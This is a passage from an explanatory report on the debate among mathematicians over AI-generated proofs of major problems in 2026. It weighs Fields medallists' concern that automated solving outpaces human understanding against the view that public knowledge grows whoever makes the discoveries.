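On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using the subject. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

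A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution and move on to the next problem without the insight being clear to anyone. The signatories warn that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

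In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds the practical argument that people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they wouldn't know what to ask a machine that only answers questions.

The new proofs give this view some support. James Maynard, one of the signatories, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought the paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Two days after the Riemann proof's release, Cornelißen wrote that nobody had understood it yet.

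In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He rejects the view that the goal is for people to develop personal understanding through slow, contemplative work, without naming anyone who holds it. He thinks people should keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

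Calegari is also impatient with the gloom, although he calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written". He argues that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures, would not have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. He wants mathematicians to focus on what they control, such as hiring, publishing and training. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas". He expects that all mathematicians will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up.

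The two sides disagree about whether human understanding will follow once the answer is known, though neither is against it. There are early signs that it can. In October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, the subject of another question about prime numbers, do not exist. Shepherd notes that William Banks and Bryce Kerr then wrote papers explaining and simplifying the proof. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the 17-million-line original, though people can't necessarily follow a shorter Lean file.

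Explaining a prover's proofs still takes people's time. Melvyn Nathanson did this for Aristotle's results on negative stamp values, but those proofs were short. In *Math 2.0*, an October lecture, Tao (2026) objects to the "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems" and calls for AI tools that support mathematicians' understanding instead. A prover that could explain its proofs as well as Nathanson eventually did would meet that need better than one that only produced more proofs.
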